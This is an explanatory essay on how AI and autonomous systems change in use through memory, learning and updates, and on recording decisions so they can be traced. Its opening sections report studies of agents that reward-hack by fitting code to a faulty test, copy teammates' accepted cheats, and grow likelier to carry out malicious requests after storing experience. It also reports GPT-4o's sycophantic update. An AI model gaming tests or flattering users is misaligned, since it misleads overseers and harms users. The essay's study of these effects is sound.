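Some of the clearest evidence that systems change in use comes from language-model agents whose underlying models stay fixed. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent work through a set of software problems three times and write down strategies that had helped. They then gave it requests for malicious code, with and without these notes. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6% with the notes. When the agent was told to treat the notes as reference material, it refused 66.9% of the requests.

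Agents can become more likely to carry out harmful requests even when they store experience only from harmless tasks. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in all seven models tested. On one set of browser tasks, the rate of carrying out harmful requests rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer input was not the cause, since the rates were 38% and 17% when the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The researchers attribute the effect to the content of the experience, which is mostly advice on how to complete tasks, with very little on when to decline them. Storing examples of refusals made the agents safer, but they then also refused some harmless requests.

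Such changes can be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable up to round 50 but much less safe at round 60. The logs showed that in between, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and had then begun to associate refunds with good ratings. Ten queries are too few to measure the size of the change precisely. But the case shows that a change can be explainable without being predictable, because the logs revealed the cause afterwards and the five earlier checks gave no warning.

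The researchers also wrote 40 short histories in sales, service, medicine and finance, and tested how seven leading models used them. In one medical example, the model reassured a person who had been shot and advised deep breathing, because similar advice had been well received before. Several of the models, including GPT-5, acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, none of them did. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the results show what a misleading memory can do, but not how often one would form in ordinary use.

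Other agents' work can have a similar effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, all built on models with fixed parameters. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

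Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's code, labelled as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. A further experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once an agent could see a teammate's accepted cheat, the cheating rate was 94%, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

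Catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents were more effective, but only if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when the cheat had already been labelled as accepted.

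Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. To predict what one of these agents would do, a developer would need to know what its neighbours had done, as well as which model it used.

Cheating still depended heavily on the model. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

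These experiments also suggest an advantage to changing an agent through its memory rather than its parameters. People can read the text that altered the agent, delete a line and rerun the agent to see whether that line was responsible, which is how Vaid isolated the effect of the labels. The change may also be easier to undo. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, 39% cheated. Developers cannot remove the effect of a week of kayaks from a network's parameters by deleting a line, but they can return to an earlier copy if they kept one.

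### Does learning invalidate certification?

In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield wrote that methods for certifying safety-critical systems, such as aircraft autopilots, assume that the system will never change. A system that learns changes its behaviour by definition, so its certificate is no longer valid once it has learned something. Winfield said this is why autopilots don't learn, though he considered the problem hard but not intractable. Gabe Goodhart of IBM has made a similar point about commercial users' trust in models with fixed parameters: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today."

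Winfield's argument is persuasive if a certificate covers the behaviour that testers observed, but weaker if it covers limits on what the system can learn. Suppose a fixed line of code keeps the ferry's passing distance between 80 m and 150 m. An authority can judge once whether every distance in that range is safe, because the distance will stay within it however much the ferry learns. In the narrow harbour, for example, the ferry will not learn to pass closer than 80 m. Whether this is enough for approval depends on the authority's rules.

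The limit works because engineers can interpret a passing distance. Keeping each of a detector's parameters within a range would offer little assurance, since many small changes can add up to a different label. With neural networks, developers can check behaviour before a change takes effect. *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that learns from its own steps how much it will slip on different kinds of ground. A newly trained model replaces the current one only if it does better on recent data that it has not trained on and its results on older data don't worsen by more than a set amount. With this check, performance on the older data deteriorated 23.1% less than without it, and the robot learned new terrain about as well. The check can only protect skills that the stored data test.

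For systems that rewrite their rules, Klös proposes a separate verification phase that uses formal models to provide guarantees about the changed rules. This is a stricter test than a comparison on old data, but it requires rules that people can read.

Winfield was writing about systems that learn, so an approval process based on his argument might exempt a frozen model. The experiments on agents suggest that his argument also applies to frozen models that keep a memory between tasks or can read other agents' work, and that these models should not be exempt.

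### Foreseeability and weapons that learn

The law of armed conflict requires those who plan and carry out attacks to take constant care to spare civilians, so they need some idea of what a weapon will do. Hua (2020) reports in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* that many scholars argue people cannot meaningfully control weapons that learn from their surroundings, because it is difficult to foresee how such a weapon will respond to something new and to understand afterwards why it acted as it did. These scholars conclude that using such weapons would be unlawful.

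The two ferries illustrate the worry. If two identical weapons spent a month with different units, they might come to treat the same vehicle differently, and a commander who took one over would need to know where it had been. The landmine in the ICRC's example at least detonates by a known process, but a learning weapon can lose even that narrower kind of predictability, because learning changes the process.

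*Algorithmic fog of war* concludes, more narrowly, that the law doesn't regulate opaque AI as such. But a lack of foreseeability and explainability makes so many legal duties hard to fulfil that using a fully opaque system could be unlawful. The article also explains why armed forces want such systems. Automation is most useful where an enemy jams communications or events move too fast for people, and these settings are often too cluttered and changeable for simple rules. So demand for flexible, opaque systems tends to be greatest where prediction is already difficult.

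Hua argues that unpredictability does not by itself make a weapon illegal. She supports a test proposed by the legal scholar Alan Schuller, which a weapon passes if it is reasonably predictable that it will comply with the law, even if no one can predict each of its actions. Hua would go further than Schuller and require developers to make compliance as predictable as they can, since it may become possible to program a weapon to minimise civilian harm. She thinks a blanket requirement for human approval before each attack could mean giving up a tool that would save civilians.

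Hua is right that predicting compliance is different from predicting individual actions, and that the law may require only the first. But the evidence for compliance has to come from the weapon as it was when tested. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues studied would have passed a test of reasonable predictability at round 50. A weapon that is frozen, or that can learn only within tested limits, could plausibly meet Schuller's standard. It is hard to see how a weapon that learns freely in combat could keep meeting it.

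### The case for learning in use

A fixed system can also become unreliable if conditions move away from those in which it was trained. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), researchers loaded a walking robot with an extra 15 kg or made it walk on a plastic sheet coated in oil. Its original controller failed in every trial. They collected about half an hour of data in each condition, used it to correct a learned model of the robot's movements, and retrained the controller inside that model. The new controller succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oil, a large improvement despite the small number of trials.

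Gains in ordinary commercial use are smaller. When Cursor compared versions of Composer, retraining on users' reactions increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argue that systems which stop learning once people start using them can't adapt to a changing world, so engineers have to rebuild them whenever they fail in a new setting. The Indian Express summarises their paper in *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*.

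A ferry would also meet changing conditions, such as a heavier load, weed on the hull or a new breakwater that alters the current. But adapting to these doesn't always require new parameters. *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports tests with a small four-rotor aircraft in shifting wind. One controller had fixed parameters and a component that inferred the wind from the most recent part of the flight. When the wind changed to a direction covered in its training, the controller regained its earlier accuracy within about one second. A method that refitted part of its model during the flight took about five seconds.

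Developers could train the ferry's controller in the same way, on a wide range of loads and currents, and let the software estimate which ones apply. Its behaviour would then depend on conditions in the last few seconds or minutes of the voyage, rather than on all conditions since the ferry's launch. An investigator can store a record of that short period, and a tester can reproduce it. This only works for conditions within the training range. For a disturbance outside that range, the aircraft's controller also had to learn from new flights.

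## How software updates alter behaviour and make old explanations wrong

An update is easier to control than online learning, because the developer decides when the system changes and can test the new version before anyone uses it. But within days, one update can change how every machine in a fleet behaves, sometimes in situations where the developer intended no change. People who understood the old version may then explain and predict the new one's behaviour wrongly.

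### How a better average can hide new failures

Suppose the imaginary ferry's developer tests two versions of the detector on the same 10,000 images. The old version gets 95% of them right and the new one 96%, so the update removes 100 errors on balance. If the two versions make their errors independently, the new one will be right on 96% of the 500 images that the old one got wrong, and wrong on 4% of the 9,500 that the old one got right:

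$$500 \times 0.96 = 480 \qquad\qquad 9{,}500 \times 0.04 = 380$$

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 9,120 | 380 |
| **Old version wrong** | 480 | 20 |

The 380 images are negative flips, cases that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. The improvement of 100 is the difference between 480 and 380, but both accuracy scores would be the same if the new version had corrected 100 images and spoiled none, or corrected all 500 and spoiled 400.

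The update could do more harm than the old version even though it makes fewer errors, because some errors are more harmful than others. The 480 corrected images might show buoys that the old detector had labelled as boats, while the 380 new errors might involve kayaks in fog. New errors can also do more harm because people and software have adapted to the old ones. The supervisor may be watching for mistakes that the ferry no longer makes, and a tracker tuned to the old detector's scores may start deleting real objects.

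Two versions usually make many of the same errors, so 380 is a high estimate. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, trained the same small image classifier twice on ImageNet. The two copies had almost equal error rates, 30.24% and 30.29%, yet on 6.44% of all the test photographs the first was right and the second was wrong. That is roughly 30% of the 21% or so that independent errors would have produced. At the same ratio, the ferry's update would cause about 116 negative flips. Yan and colleagues also compared AlexNet, an early image network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152, and about 3% of the photographs were still negative flips.

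### Training a new version to keep the old one's successes

Developers can reduce negative flips by penalising them during training. In the method that Yan and colleagues propose, focal distillation, the new network learns from labelled images as usual, but the training program also compares its scores with the old network's and adds a penalty for the difference:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + (\alpha + \beta c)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

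Here $L_{\text{labels}}$ is the ordinary loss, and $s_{\text{new}}$ and $s_{\text{old}}$ are the two networks' lists of scores for one image. The value of $c$ is 1 if the old network got that image right and 0 if it did not. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, a given difference between the two lists adds six times as much to the loss when the old network got the image right, so the new network is freer to differ where the old one was wrong.

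For the two copies of the small classifier, this reduced negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. But the weights need careful tuning. With $\beta = 20$, negative flips rose to 6.94% and the error rate to 33.55%. Applying the penalty only to images that the old network got right also worked poorly, and Yan and colleagues think the penalty has to cover all the images for the new network to imitate the old one.

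The method can reduce accuracy much more when the new version ought to be a real improvement. In one test, a larger classifier trained on more data replaced the small one. Focal distillation reduced negative flips from 3.56% to 2.44% but raised the error rate from 23.81% to 27.90%. Per 10,000 photographs, that is about 110 fewer negative flips and 410 more errors in total. A developer would accept this only if a new error did several times as much harm as an old one.

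Yan and colleagues got better results by making each version an ensemble of 16 networks and averaging their scores. The networks' individual quirks partly cancel out in the average, so two ensembles agree more often than two single networks. Negative flips fell to 1.70% and accuracy improved. But each ensemble had 187 million parameters, compared with 12 million for a single network, and the researchers consider that impractical for large systems.

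### Negative flips in language models and agents

Updating a language model can also introduce new errors, even when overall accuracy improves. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of four families of openly available models. On 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, the change from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, but the new model gave wrong answers to 365 (29%) of the 1,245 questions the old one had answered correctly. For instance, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new one chose the howler monkey.

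Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since negative flips were more common where the old model had been less confident. They were also much rarer on easier material, with Qwen3 losing only 31 of 1,196 correct answers on a set of school mathematics problems. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the losses, because Sheng and Lu made each model choose its most probable next token at every step. However, the models were fairly small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Qwen3's explicit reasoning was switched off, so the rates may differ for the leading models.

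A company could keep the old model running and use it for requests that the new one is likely to get wrong, but those requests are hard to identify. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, including the new model's confidence and how far the two versions' probabilities differed, and none worked best across all tasks and updates. On the multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence was a good guide when the researchers already knew that the old model had been right. By this measure, a randomly chosen negative flip (a question the old model got right and the new one got wrong) looked riskier than a randomly chosen other case 82–85% of the time. In use, nobody knows in advance which old answers are right, and without that knowledge the figure fell to 59–63%, where 50% is chance.

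The researchers also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the most successful of three trials, on a small set of programming problems, this fixed 29% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, it fixed a similar share but did not improve overall accuracy, because the old model failed on some requests that the new one would have answered correctly.

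There is much less research on agents. Sheng and Lu suggest that future work study changes to an agent's instructions or surrounding software. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines the retriever, a component that many agents use to find documents for a language model to read. Developers can replace a retriever without changing the language model, and the study measures which individual queries get worse results when they do. It also cites a training method by Schumann and colleagues that blends the old and new parameters to reduce negative flips while keeping most of the improvement. That method needs two compatible sets of parameters, so it cannot be used when a company buys an unrelated retriever from another supplier.

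An update can also make a model withhold answers it used to get right. This may happen when a model learns to decline questions it can't answer but declines too often. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) leaves the answering model unchanged and adds a separate veto, with a threshold based on how many correct answers it would suppress. The only possible new failure is then an unnecessary refusal, which is easier to predict than an arbitrary wrong answer.

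### Changes between versions of ChatGPT

People who use a model through a company's website or programming interface may get a new version without installing anything. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that their behaviour had changed substantially on some tasks. In a programming test, the June versions' code ran exactly as returned less often, partly because they added formatting marks around it, which stopped even sound programs from running.

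Critics objected that such a result shows a change in format, not a loss of ability. They were right, and anyone who concluded from this test that GPT-4 had become a worse programmer had the wrong explanation. But the update would still have broken an agent that ran the model's output directly. Sheng and Lu extracted the program from each answer before running it, so formatting alone is less likely to explain their negative flips in code.

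Comparing two versions also does not show what happened between them. *ChatLog* (2023) therefore recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks at monthly and daily intervals. Such records can show when behaviour changed, but outside researchers still have to infer what the company altered.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that the company began releasing on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI had not intended this and recognised that it could endanger people's mental health. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April and returned users to an earlier version.

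In an initial statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison on his website, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The cause is similar to that of Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits, since in both cases a company trained a model on reactions that were an imperfect measure of what it wanted. OpenAI's immediate remedy was to reverse the update that caused the fault. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published by OpenAI, lists further measures, including changes to training and to the model's standing instructions, and puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week.

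Counting negative flips might not have revealed the problem, because the method only works on questions with right and wrong answers. A flattering reply to a question about someone's business plan may contain no factual error.

### Updates that caused or repaired faults in cars

US manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and these filings often include a detailed history of the software. A software "recall" rarely requires taking the car to a garage, because the company can usually send the fix wirelessly.

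Tesla's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), describes a software update that caused a fault and another that repaired it two days later. On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent the first update to a limited group of drivers testing its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Beta). The update introduced a communication fault between two chips, which appeared when a car woke from a mode in which one chip had been asleep. The neural networks that processed video on that chip then ran less consistently and sometimes reported negative speeds for other vehicles. This could trigger false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking.

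Drivers began to complain the next morning. Within hours, Tesla had cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, it switched off the collision warnings and automatic braking, restored earlier software, or did both. By that evening its engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had identified the cause, and on Monday Tesla began to install a corrected version. The recall covered 11,728 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. Once engineers could reproduce the fault, it was easy to explain because it lay in conventional software. But its visible effect was a strange output from a neural network, and a reviewer who examined only the network's parameters would not have found the cause.

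Waymo's driverless taxis had a less obvious fault in 2025. They already had a feature that made them move on if they were blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature caused no known trouble with school buses until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo engineers identified the problem in October and installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

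An engineer who compared the feature's code before and after the August update would have found no relevant difference. The rule was the same, but it now received different predictions, so the old explanation of how cars behaved around school buses was no longer correct.

One software update caused Waymo's robotaxis to drive around stopped school buses and another was meant to fix this, but it is uncertain how well the fix worked. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin's school district had counted 20 citations since the start of the school year by 1 December 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix in November 2026 because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing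 it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

The count alone doesn't prove that the repair failed. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the repair lasted about a year. Some later incidents may have had other causes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes one such incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, the car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Someone who knew about the August fault could easily have blamed it for this incident too.

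Waymo's other recall filings from this period do not name an update as the cause:

- **Gates and chains.** Cars had collided with gates, chains and similar barriers since at least December 2022. A release of November 2024 greatly reduced the risk, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo filed the recall the following May, months after every affected car had the new software.
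- **Flooded roads.** In April 2026, a car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down but kept going. Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive, and was still working on a final remedy when it submitted NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).
- **Freeway construction zones.** Cars drove into construction zones in Arizona and California in April and May 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the remedy as an update, which Waymo installed between 16 and 29 June.

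Two more recalls came in November 2026. One concerned a car that stopped for a police officer directing traffic, then had a collision after something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had completed an update to fix this on 6 November, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports. The other concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes, a problem for which Waymo had no final remedy. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* counts 11 such incidents between 1 October and 9 November, a few months after the June update meant to improve behaviour in construction zones. Waymo again took its cars off freeways.

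### How explanations expire

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. For example, the kayak that the ferry passed at dusk scored 0.31, below the tracker's threshold of 0.50. Engineers might add a lamp to the recorded image, run the detector again and find that the ferry would have slowed down if the kayak had carried one. This finding is useful to an investigator, and kayakers can act on it.

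Suppose that, for images close to this one, the score rises by about 0.02 for each candela of lamp brightness. A lamp of 10 candela then brings it to

$$0.31 + 0.02 \times 10 = 0.51$$

The harbour authority advises kayakers to buy such lamps. A month later, the developer installs a detector that is better on average but less sensitive to small lights, and the score now rises by only 0.015 per candela. The same lamp now produces a score of 0.46, so the tracker ignores the kayak. The explanation of the original incident is still true of the version that was running that evening, but it can no longer be used to predict whether the system will track the kayak, even though the kayak, the lamp and the harbour are the same.

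Researchers have studied this problem mainly in decisions about people, such as loan applications, where they call the advice "algorithmic recourse". *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) examines what happens when a developer retrains a model on data from a later period, data from a different place or data with errors corrected. In each case, the new model could reject people who had done what the old one required. The paper also proves a trade-off between the effort of following the advice and the risk that an update will invalidate it. The easiest advice to follow tends to bring a case only just above the threshold, as with the lamp that raises the score to 0.51, so a small shift is enough to undo it.

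Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed a method called ROAR that looks for advice able to survive a range of possible updates. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \Big[\, \ell\big(M_{\theta+\delta}(x')\big) + \lambda\, c(x, x') \Big]$$

The original case is $x$, and $x'$ is the changed case that the advice recommends. $M_{\theta+\delta}$ is the model after an update shifts its parameters by $\delta$, and $\Delta$ is the set of shifts that the developer wants to guard against. The term $\ell$ is large when the model doesn't give the desired result, $c$ measures the effort of getting from $x$ to $x'$, and $\lambda$ sets how much that effort counts. The method searches for the shift that would most damage the current advice, changes the advice so that it works better under that shift, and repeats.

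For the kayak, suppose the developer expects future versions to add between 0.015 and 0.025 to the score per candela. The worst case is 0.015, and the lamp then needs at least

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.31}{0.015} \approx 12.7 \text{ candela}$$

A 13-candela lamp would work with every version in that range and would cost slightly more. But if an update reduced the effect to 0.010, the score would be only 0.44 and the advice would fail again.

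Upadhyay and colleagues derived a lower bound on the probability that an update will invalidate ordinary advice, and proved that their more robust advice takes only a limited amount of extra effort to follow. These results make their method, ROAR, attractive if developers can estimate roughly how much a model will change. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) explains that ROAR uses a simple linear approximation of the model near the case in question and guards against shifts within a fixed range around the approximation's current values. Later methods replace this range with probability distributions, so developers can treat some shifts as more likely than others, but realistic distributions are hard to specify before the next version exists. Waymo's August update would have been a difficult case for any of these methods, because the important change was in how two components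 worked together.

Formal proofs about a network also have to be redone after retraining. Each proof about ACAS Xu, for example, applies to only one set of parameters. Even if a new image classifier is more accurate overall, deliberate tampering with particular images may fool it where it did not fool the old one. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls these cases robustness negative flips.

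Developers can check whether an old explanation still holds by running the recorded dusk image through the new version, with and without the lamp, before they install it on the ferry. To do this, they need to have kept the image, the earlier result and a note of the version that produced it.

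## Recording a decision so that its logic can be followed

One image and its score are not enough to follow a whole decision, because every component between the camera and the thrusters can affect the outcome.

### What a decision trace holds

In a contribution to Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel's *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, Klös proposed a way to retrace the decisions of her rule-based software. For each adaptation, a record holds the trigger (the goal that the system was failing to meet), the context (the state of the system and its surroundings), the chosen rule, the expected effect and the actual effect. An engineer can use it to see why an adaptation was necessary, why the system chose this one, what assumptions the choice was based on and what happened as a result.

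The imaginary ferry's trace must also record which software and model versions were running. It should include intermediate results, such as the detector's score, to help show where in the chain an error began. It should also list the options that the planner rejected. Winikoff notes in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* that it may be possible to track which components helped select an action. To explain why the system did not do something else, engineers need either a record of the alternatives or a way to explore them with the component itself.

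Suppose the developer raised the tracker's threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 some time ago, to prevent needless turns, and has just installed a new detector. One evening, the ferry turns for a kayak that is crossing from right to left. The trace might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera image; objects already tracked; the ferry's position and speed |
| Versions and settings | Software release 8, detector 12, threshold 0.60 |
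| Goal | Stay at least 50 m from small boats |
| Intermediate results | "Kayak" score 0.62; kayak 150 m ahead, moving left |
| Rule applied | Pass behind a crossing boat |
| Options rejected | Hold course (would pass at 12 m); slow by 2 knots (22 m) |
| Action | Turn 15 degrees to the right |
| Expected effect | Pass at 50 m or more |
| Actual effect | Passed at 54 m |

A reviewer can see that the tracker reported the kayak to the planner because the score exceeded the threshold, and that both rejected options would have taken the ferry too close to the kayak. If the actual distance had been 30 m, the trace would have shown that the planner applied its rule correctly but relied on a wrong assumption, perhaps about the current. The ferry can fill in the last entry only after the manoeuvre, and only from its own sensors. If it passes a swimmer the detector missed, that entry won't include the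 swimmer either.

A system that learns also needs a record of how its rules changed. Klös proposes storing the original rule, any evidence against it, the result of the learning, and whether the system learned from observation or from simulation. If it learned from simulation, the record also includes the formula it used to score possible rules and the simulation models as they were at the time, because the system keeps updating them.

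For the ferry that learns its passing distance from other vessels, a list of the distances it observed, in order, would be enough to recalculate every step. A neural network that learns in use would need a much larger log, containing every training case or frequent copies of its parameters.

### Replaying the kayak decision

The turn surprises the supervisor, because the ferry held its course when it met a similar kayak the week before. The developer replays the recorded inputs through the previous release. The old detector gives the kayak a score of 0.57, below the threshold, so the tracker ignores it and the planner doesn't turn the ferry at that moment. Only the detector differs between the two releases, so the update explains the change in behavior.

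If an update changes several components, the developer has to replay the inputs with one change at a time. Suppose that the same update had replaced the detector and raised the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60:

| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Old detector (score 0.57)** | Turn | No turn |
| **New detector (score 0.62)** | Turn | Turn |

The old release (top left) and the new one (bottom right) both turn, so comparing only whole releases would suggest that the update made no difference. The other two combinations show that the higher threshold would have prevented the turn if the developer had kept the old detector. The same method works for faults like the one in Waymo's taxis, where an unchanged feature began to receive different predictions about other vehicles. Engineers could run the feature on both the old and new predictions and compare the results.

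The trace and the replay narrow the question down to one component and one image, but they don't explain why the new network gave this image 0.62. Explaining that requires methods that examine the network itself.

Replay also becomes less informative after the first decision that differs. With the old release, the ferry would have gone straight on, and a few seconds later its camera would have been somewhere else. The recording contains only what the camera recorded during the turn. The developer needs a simulation to find out how close the old release would have come to the kayak, and the answer depends on how accurately the simulation represents the water, the ferry and the kayaker.

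### Linking the records of different components

Winikoff recommends a separate recorder for each component, because a rule-based planner and an image classifier need to store different things. He imagines an investigator querying a driverless car about why it failed to stop for a pedestrian. The first explanation is that another car was close behind and no alternative manoeuvre was available. Follow-up questions lead to the image component, which had not recognised the pedestrian as human because packages hid part of the body. The investigator can follow this chain only if each record refers to the records it depends on.

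Fey and Drechsler, in *Self-Explaining Digital Systems*, built such links into the controller of a small robot. The robot drives towards noise when its battery is strong and towards light otherwise, and it halves its speed when the battery is low. Whenever a module acts, it stores the causes in a small memory and sends the memory address along with its output as a tag for that event. The next module stores this tag among the causes of its own action. A reviewer can follow the tags back from a motor command to the sensor readings and written requirements behind it.

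In one case, the battery reading was low when the main module chose a direction but had risen to medium by the time the motor module set the speed. A log with a single battery value for the whole decision would not have shown the change. Fey and Drechsler leave open whether the behaviour was a fault, since that depends on what the designers wanted.

The code that writes a trace can also contain errors, and a reviewer might then follow a chain of causes that didn't produce the action. Fey and Drechsler therefore used formal verification to check explanations against behaviour. They proved, for example, that whenever the main module's explanation is "straight", both motors run forwards at full speed. A ferry company could check its planner's explanations in a similar way.

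Some agents are easier to trace because of how engineers build them. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher have long argued for leaving an autonomous system's high-level decisions to an agent with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The ferry's planner could hold the belief that a kayak is ahead, the goal of staying 50 m away and a plan to pass behind it. Its log would be close to an explanation, because people naturally explain behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, as Winikoff notes. But the belief about the kayak comes from the detector, which remains a black box.

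### Flight recorders for robots

In 2017, Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an "ethical black box", named after an aircraft's flight recorder. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), if the box stored each internal state of a robot's ethical reasoning, an accident investigator could discover exactly why the robot had made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a robot that reasons with written rules, but storing a neural network's internal states doesn't make them readable.

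Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The draft has fields for sensor readings, camera images, motor commands, the motors' actual positions, and a code for each decision together with its reason. Nearly all of these are optional, including the decision and its reason, and so is the robot's version number. This lets very different robots use the same format, but a robot could conform to the draft without storing any decisions, so conformity alone doesn't make decisions traceable.

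The team later tested a recorder of this kind on a powered exoskeleton, a wearable device that helps a person lift heavy objects. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes how volunteers acted out two accidents in a mock warehouse. In the first, a worker fell during a scuffle with a colleague, Paul, who was wearing the exoskeleton. In the second, a box fell on Paul's face while he worked alone. Two volunteer investigators, who had not seen the events, interviewed the people involved and examined the log.

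The recorder was meant to store 12 values every second, including signals from the wearer's muscles, but a minor fault that day prevented it from storing the muscle signals. The investigators could still explain the second accident with high confidence, because every value in the log fell to zero when the organisers deliberately disconnected the exoskeleton's power. For the first accident, the log showed no arm movement at the time of the scuffle, which suggested that Paul had not pushed his colleague. But the investigators couldn't be confident without the muscle signals, and a log with one reading per second might also miss a quick push.

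The investigators recommended an alarm to warn the wearer if the muscle sensors fail. A ferry should likewise alert its supervisor when its recorder stops receiving the detector's scores. Otherwise, the company may discover the gap only after an accident.

### Histories that people can search

Questions about a system's behaviour over weeks need a longer record than a flight recorder's, which covers the moments before an accident. *Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Parra Ullauri, 2022) describes storing a system's whole history in a database searchable by time. Each entry links a decision to the observation behind it, the actions available and the system's estimate of how good each action was. The database saves space by adding a new copy of an item only when the item changes.

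He tested it on two simulated flying base stations, which used reinforcement learning to work out where to fly to connect as many of 1,050 phone users as possible. The record showed when a station had not chosen the action it rated highest. Learning systems do this deliberately to find out whether another action works better, and here it happened in 1.4% to 8% of decisions, depending on the learning method. If a learning ferry made an odd turn, a reviewer could use the rejected options and their estimated values to tell whether the turn resulted from a wrong estimate or the planner was testing another action.

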